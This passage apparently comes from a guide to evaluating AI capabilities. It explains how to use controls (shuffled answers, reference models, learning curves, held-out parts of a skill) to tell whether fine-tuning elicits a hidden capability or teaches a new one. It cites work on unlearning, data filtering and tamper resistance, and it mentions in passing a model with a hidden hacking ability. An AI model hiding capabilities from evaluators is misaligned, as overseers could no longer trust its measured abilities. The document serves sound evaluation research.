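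The figure for Opus excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures lowers it to 14. The simplest scaffold also gave models different tools from the other two, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning or review. Still, a strong model may gain more than a weak one because it can follow a plan or notice its own mistakes, so a large gain for the strong model alone doesn't mean the scaffold solved the task.

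The evaluator could try her line-marking script on a small model known to be poor at security. If the model's score rises from 5 to 55, the script is supplying most of the answers. If the score stays at 5, she should read the transcripts to check whether the small model understood the marks before she credits the larger model with the skill.

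## Controls that show what the modification added

A control is a comparison run that differs from the main one in a known way, such as trying a scaffold on a weak model. Controls can also help show how much of a fine-tuned model's uplift comes from the answer format, from what fine-tuning taught it, or from a capability it already had. The idea comes from research on the internal states of language models, where training a measuring tool could create the ability researchers wanted to detect.

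### Control tasks for probes

Researchers train probes, which are small classifiers, on a model's internal states to find out what information the states contain. If a probe can label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, the states may contain that information. But the probe trains on thousands of labeled sentences, so it may have learned to label words from those sentences instead.

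Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model couldn't have known the random labels, so the probe had to memorize them. Hewitt and Liang subtracted its accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one:

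selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results, in percent, for probes trained on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes were similarly accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorized random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Training on fewer sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective, because learning the real labels takes fewer examples than memorizing random ones.

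*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task doesn't look much like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same label in every sentence, so the best strategy is simply to memorize the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring description length instead, which doesn't require researchers to tune the probe until it is selective.

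The control also assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels, and this is a bigger problem for fine-tuning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through the language model itself and found that it got 74.48% of the random labels right, but the language model could have helped. In fine-tuning, the network that learns is also the one the evaluator wants to measure, so subtracting a control score can't separate what the training added from what the model already had as cleanly as it can with a separate probe.

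### The deployed system on the same items

The simplest control for the programming assistant is the deployed system, run on the same 100 programs with the same scoring script and number of attempts. If it also scored 60, the fine-tuning would have added nothing. It actually scored 20, so the fine-tuning made a difference, but this comparison doesn't show what kind of difference.

This comparison can mislead if the evaluator puts more work into one side. If she spends a week improving the fine-tuned copy and gives the deployed system the first prompt she thinks of, some of the 40-point uplift reflects her week of work. She should spend similar effort on the deployed system's prompt and include a version that spells out the answer format.

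She should also compare the results program by program. An uplift of 40 could mean that the copy solves every program the deployed system solved plus 40 more, or that it solves 50 new ones and fails 10 that the deployed system solved. In the second case, the two systems together can solve 70, and the copy's score of 60 leaves out the 10 that only the deployed system solved.

As in METR's protocol, the evaluator should choose her prompts, learning rate and stopping point on separate development tasks before she runs the test. If the copy scores 75 on the development tasks and 60 on the test, she may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks, or the test may be harder. Similar scores make overfitting less likely, unless the two sets contain near-copies of the same programs. Even a perfect split can't rule out the possibility that training taught the copy the skill being tested.

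### Shuffled answers

The evaluator can estimate how much the copy gained from the answer format by training another copy on the same 2,000 programs with the line numbers shuffled among them. The format and amount of training stay the same, but the answers no longer match the programs. In the example, this copy's score rises from 20 to 28. If it had risen to 60, the uplift would not have required correct answers, and teaching would be unlikely to explain it.

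Shuffling the labels preserves the answer format. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), audio models followed the required format just as often when the examples in their prompt had shuffled labels. *OraclePhys* (2026) fine-tuned a copy of a model on structural mechanics with shuffled answers as a placebo. This copy scored close to the base model but did worse on some questions about changes to a structure.

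That decline shows how the control can underestimate the format's contribution. Training on wrong answers may suppress the right answers in the model's output without removing them from its internal states. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) found that probes could read the right answers from a model's internal states about as well after training on random labels as before. The shuffled copy's 8-point gain might therefore combine a 14-point gain from the format with a 6-point loss from learning to answer wrongly.

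Training a copy on shuffled answers can also overestimate the format's contribution. If most flaws are near the end of a program, the copy can still learn to guess late lines. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) supplements ordinary shuffling with a stricter control that changes half the answers but keeps the frequency of each answer word the same. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes, shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. In the programming test, the evaluator could control for guesses based on length by shuffling line numbers only among programs of similar length.

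The experiments with random rewards suggest that training can bring out a real skill even without useful answers. Training on shuffled answers is therefore better for ruling out new knowledge as the source of a gain than for showing that the gain comes only from format.

### A reference model with the same training

The evaluator can also train a reference model that she believes lacks the capability on the same 2,000 correct examples. If the reference model also reached 60, the examples would be enough to explain the tested model's score. If it reached only 28, teaching would be a less likely explanation for the rest of the tested model's gain. The reference model actually scored 45, which is between these two cases.

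The choice of reference model can distort the comparison. A smaller model may learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the capability. A model of similar strength may have the same hidden skill. The auditing games also showed that even benign models can improve after training. Ideally, the only difference between the two models would be that the reference model never learned the relevant material.

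In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models close to this ideal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats from the text for others. They aimed to make open-weight models safer, but the filtered models also show how much training it takes to add knowledge that a model never had.

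On 868 multiple-choice questions about this area of biology, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing would give 25%. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards, which suppressed knowledge after pre-training, usually failed within a few hundred.

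To test whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 questions from other tests, after removing those that might teach the filtered knowledge. Their scores rose by 2.07 and 1.96 points. The gap between them stayed almost unchanged at 9.8 points, so lack of practice with the format evidently didn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

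In the same project, researchers trained some filtered models on false documents about biology, expecting their accuracy to fall, but their scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents drew the models' attention to biological concepts and helped them exploit clues in the questions. A gain from training on shuffled answers may therefore reflect more than learning the answer format.

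Training such a model for every evaluation would be expensive. The pre-training runs for *Deep Ignorance* used a computing contract worth $476,000, and a frontier model would cost far more. A cheaper option is to use an earlier version of the tested model, saved during pre-training. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the same post-training to such versions to check whether better scores for writing how-to instructions came only from learning the format. If they did, weaker versions should have improved about as much. The results suggested that format was not the only cause, but an earlier version can also improve less because it learns more slowly from the same training.

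More recent work shows how much the choice of reference model matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much fine-tuning models needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model whose pre-training had left out individual medical words and phrases needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then had it suppressed. A model whose pre-training had left out whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the suppressed model.

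Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents in *DETER*, but during pre-training they periodically trained one model to predict medical text badly. At about 1 billion parameters, this suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, while a model trained without medical documents but not suppressed needed 0.10 million. An evaluator who used the suppressed model as a reference could wrongly conclude that a tested model learned suspiciously fast, because the reference learned unusually slowly.

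### Learning curves

As with EDL, the evaluator can train separate copies of the same model on 10, 100, 500 and 2,000 examples and give each copy the same test to see when the improvement happens. A large jump after 10 examples followed by little further improvement suggests elicitation, while a gradual rise suggests teaching. Rathi and Radford saw this difference in their medical experiments, where the suppressed model began with a much worse prediction score but improved almost at once, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

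An early jump can also come from learning the format or one simple rule, so the evaluator needs a curve for the shuffled copy too. A slow rise doesn't prove that a capability was missing. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes forgetting as two processes: a loss of access shared by all old facts, and a slower erosion of each fact. The loss of access can make knowledge look absent when a few old examples would restore it.

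*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on a set of grammar rules, then fine-tuned it on data that left out some of the rules. The longer this fine-tuning lasted, the longer the network took to relearn the omitted rules. Relearning time began to increase while a probe could still detect these rules almost perfectly in the network's internal states. A model can therefore need a lot of training to show something it still represents internally.

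### Parts of the skill left out of training

In another control, the evaluator trains the model on one part of a skill and tests it on a part that the training couldn't have taught. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this control in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. If knowledge returns after a little fine-tuning, it may have been hidden all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again.

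Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, then divided them into five groups of 157. They retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The retraining included none of the tested facts, so a correct answer beyond chance had to depend on something the model still knew. They compared the result with the original model's score after the same retraining:

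recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested unlearning method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact. Most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. The figure slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, recovery is about 83%.

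The researchers also checked that retraining couldn't teach the answers. They invented birthdays for people with random names, then took a model that had never seen these birthdays and retrained it on four of the five groups. Its best score on the remaining group was 31.2%, close to guessing. A model that had learned the birthdays and then hidden some of them improved from 35% to 83% after retraining.

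A failure to recover the facts is harder to interpret. If each fact is hidden in a different way, training on some may not recover the others. For two of the three unlearning methods, this training mostly failed to recover birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning, though Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge learned this way is easier to erase than knowledge from pre-training.

Deeb and Roger's method is also harder to apply to skills such as programming, their example, because practice on some tasks helps with others. The evaluator could train the assistant on six kinds of security flaw and test it on six others, but a method for tracing user input might help with all twelve. She should therefore give the reference model the same restricted training. If the tested model's score on the untrained kinds rises from 20 to 50 and the reference model's rises only to 25, elicitation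 becomes more plausible. If both rise to 50, the training probably taught a general method or the answer format. If neither improves, the tested model may still have a skill that it shows only for particular flaws, like Oak's hidden hacking ability.

O'Brien and colleagues went further and fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which couldn't teach the missing biology. Models pre-trained on filtered data didn't improve on questions about biological threats, but models whose knowledge had been suppressed after pre-training quickly recovered it. An evaluator can run a similar test by training on unrelated text. A large gain would suggest a hidden capability or a general change in how the model answers.

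### Dividing up the 40 points

The evaluator now has these results for the programming assistant:

| Model and training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model, correct answers | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Reference model, correct answers | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Tested model, shuffled answers | 20% | 28% | 8 points |

About 8 points of the 40-point gain come from the format. Training raises the score of a model without the capability by 25 points. If the format helps both models equally, it accounts for 8 of those 25, and a model can learn the other 17 from the examples. That leaves 40 − 8 − 17 = 15 points unexplained.

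The format may help the two models differently, so the evaluator should also train a shuffled copy of the reference model. Suppose it reaches 22. Correct answers add 60 − 28 = 32 points to the tested model's score and 45 − 22 = 23 to the reference model's, which leaves 9 points of the tested model's gain unexplained. This calculation applies Hewitt and Liang's selectivity to each model and compares the results.

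The test is also too small to measure the difference precisely. With 100 programs, the 15-point difference between scores of 60 and 45 has a standard error of about 7 points if the results are independent, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 1 to 29 points. Comparing the models program by program may narrow this interval, but the evaluator should also repeat the training, because results can vary between runs.

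The 15 points also don't measure how much capability was hidden, even if both models learn equally fast. The tested model might already have had the skill that the examples taught the reference model, in which case all 32 points beyond the format could come from eliciting that skill rather than teaching it.

### Why the remainder may be faster learning

The tested model may also have learned more from the same examples than the comparison model did, without having had any hidden capability. It might know more about programming in general, or the training settings might suit it better. Rathi and Radford reduced the second problem by choosing the learning rate that worked best for each model, as did Glarou and Jaggi. The evaluator should search equally thoroughly for good settings for both models.

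Two models that give the same answers can learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is a × b. One version has a = b = 1 and another has a = 8 and b = 1/8, so both output 1. If training takes a small gradient step to increase the output, the change is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first version and about 64 in the second. The second version initially learns about 32 times faster, even though it had no more capability before training.

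Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, applied a similar rescaling to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The rescaling in principle left the models' answers unchanged. After the same number of updates, the filtered model got 58.5% of the training questions right without rescaling and 69.3% with it, close to the original unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

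Rosati and colleagues argue that filtering may offer little or no protection against tampering. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since it used only three training runs per model and one training method. On questions left out of training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the original unfiltered model scored 60.0%, so rescaling may not have closed the whole gap. But the result shows that faster learning alone is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

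Learning curves can help the evaluator choose between the two explanations. The table shows invented scores for the reference model and two possible versions of the tested model, one with 15 points of hidden capability and one that just learns faster.

| Training examples | Reference model | Tested model with hidden capability | Tested model that learns faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
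| 10 | 27 | 41 | 28 |
| 100 | 32 | 47 | 37 |
| 500 | 39 | 54 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 45 | 60 | 60 |

The 15-point gap appears after very few examples if the capability was hidden and easy to bring out, but grows with the number of examples if the tested model learns faster. But a capability that is hard to bring out could also produce a gradually growing gap, and a fast learner could produce an early gap by picking up a simple rule from 10 examples.

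The evaluator could therefore measure learning speed on a skill neither model can already have, such as using a newly invented notation. If the tested model gains 40 points there while the reference gains 25, faster learning could explain the whole remainder. But a model may learn quickly in one subject and slowly in another. The evaluator could get more direct evidence by having the deployed system repeatedly attempt the programs that only the fine-tuned copy solved.

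### What an evaluation report should state

Naming the training method isn't enough. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do either. A reader who wants to tell elicitation from teaching needs the following information:

- **The target:** which system the score describes, who is supposed to be using it, and whether they could make the same modification.
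- **The baseline:** the deployed system's score on the same items, with a clear format instruction and comparable effort on the prompt, and its results over repeated attempts.
- **The modification:** the number, source and content of the training examples, their overlap with the test, the training settings, and every tool or instruction in the scaffold.
- **The selection:** how many versions the evaluator tried, which tasks she used to choose among them, and whether she looked at test scores before choosing.
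- **The controls:** scores before and after training for the shuffled copy and the reference model, with the evidence that the reference model lacks the capability.
- **The course of learning:** scores after different numbers of examples, and on parts of the skill left out of training.
- **The uncertainty:** the number of test items and training runs, the spread between runs, and the results for each item.
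- **The interpretation:** which part of the uplift the evaluator attributes to format, elicitation or teaching, and which part she can't explain.

For the programming assistant, the interpretation might read: "The deployed system found 20 of 100 flaws, and a copy fine-tuned on 2,000 examples found 60. About 8 points of the increase appear to come from the answer format. The same training raised a reference model's score by 25 points, so teaching could account for much of the rest. The remaining 15 points could reflect a hidden capability or faster learning. We have not shown that customers can get a score of 60 without fine-tuning."
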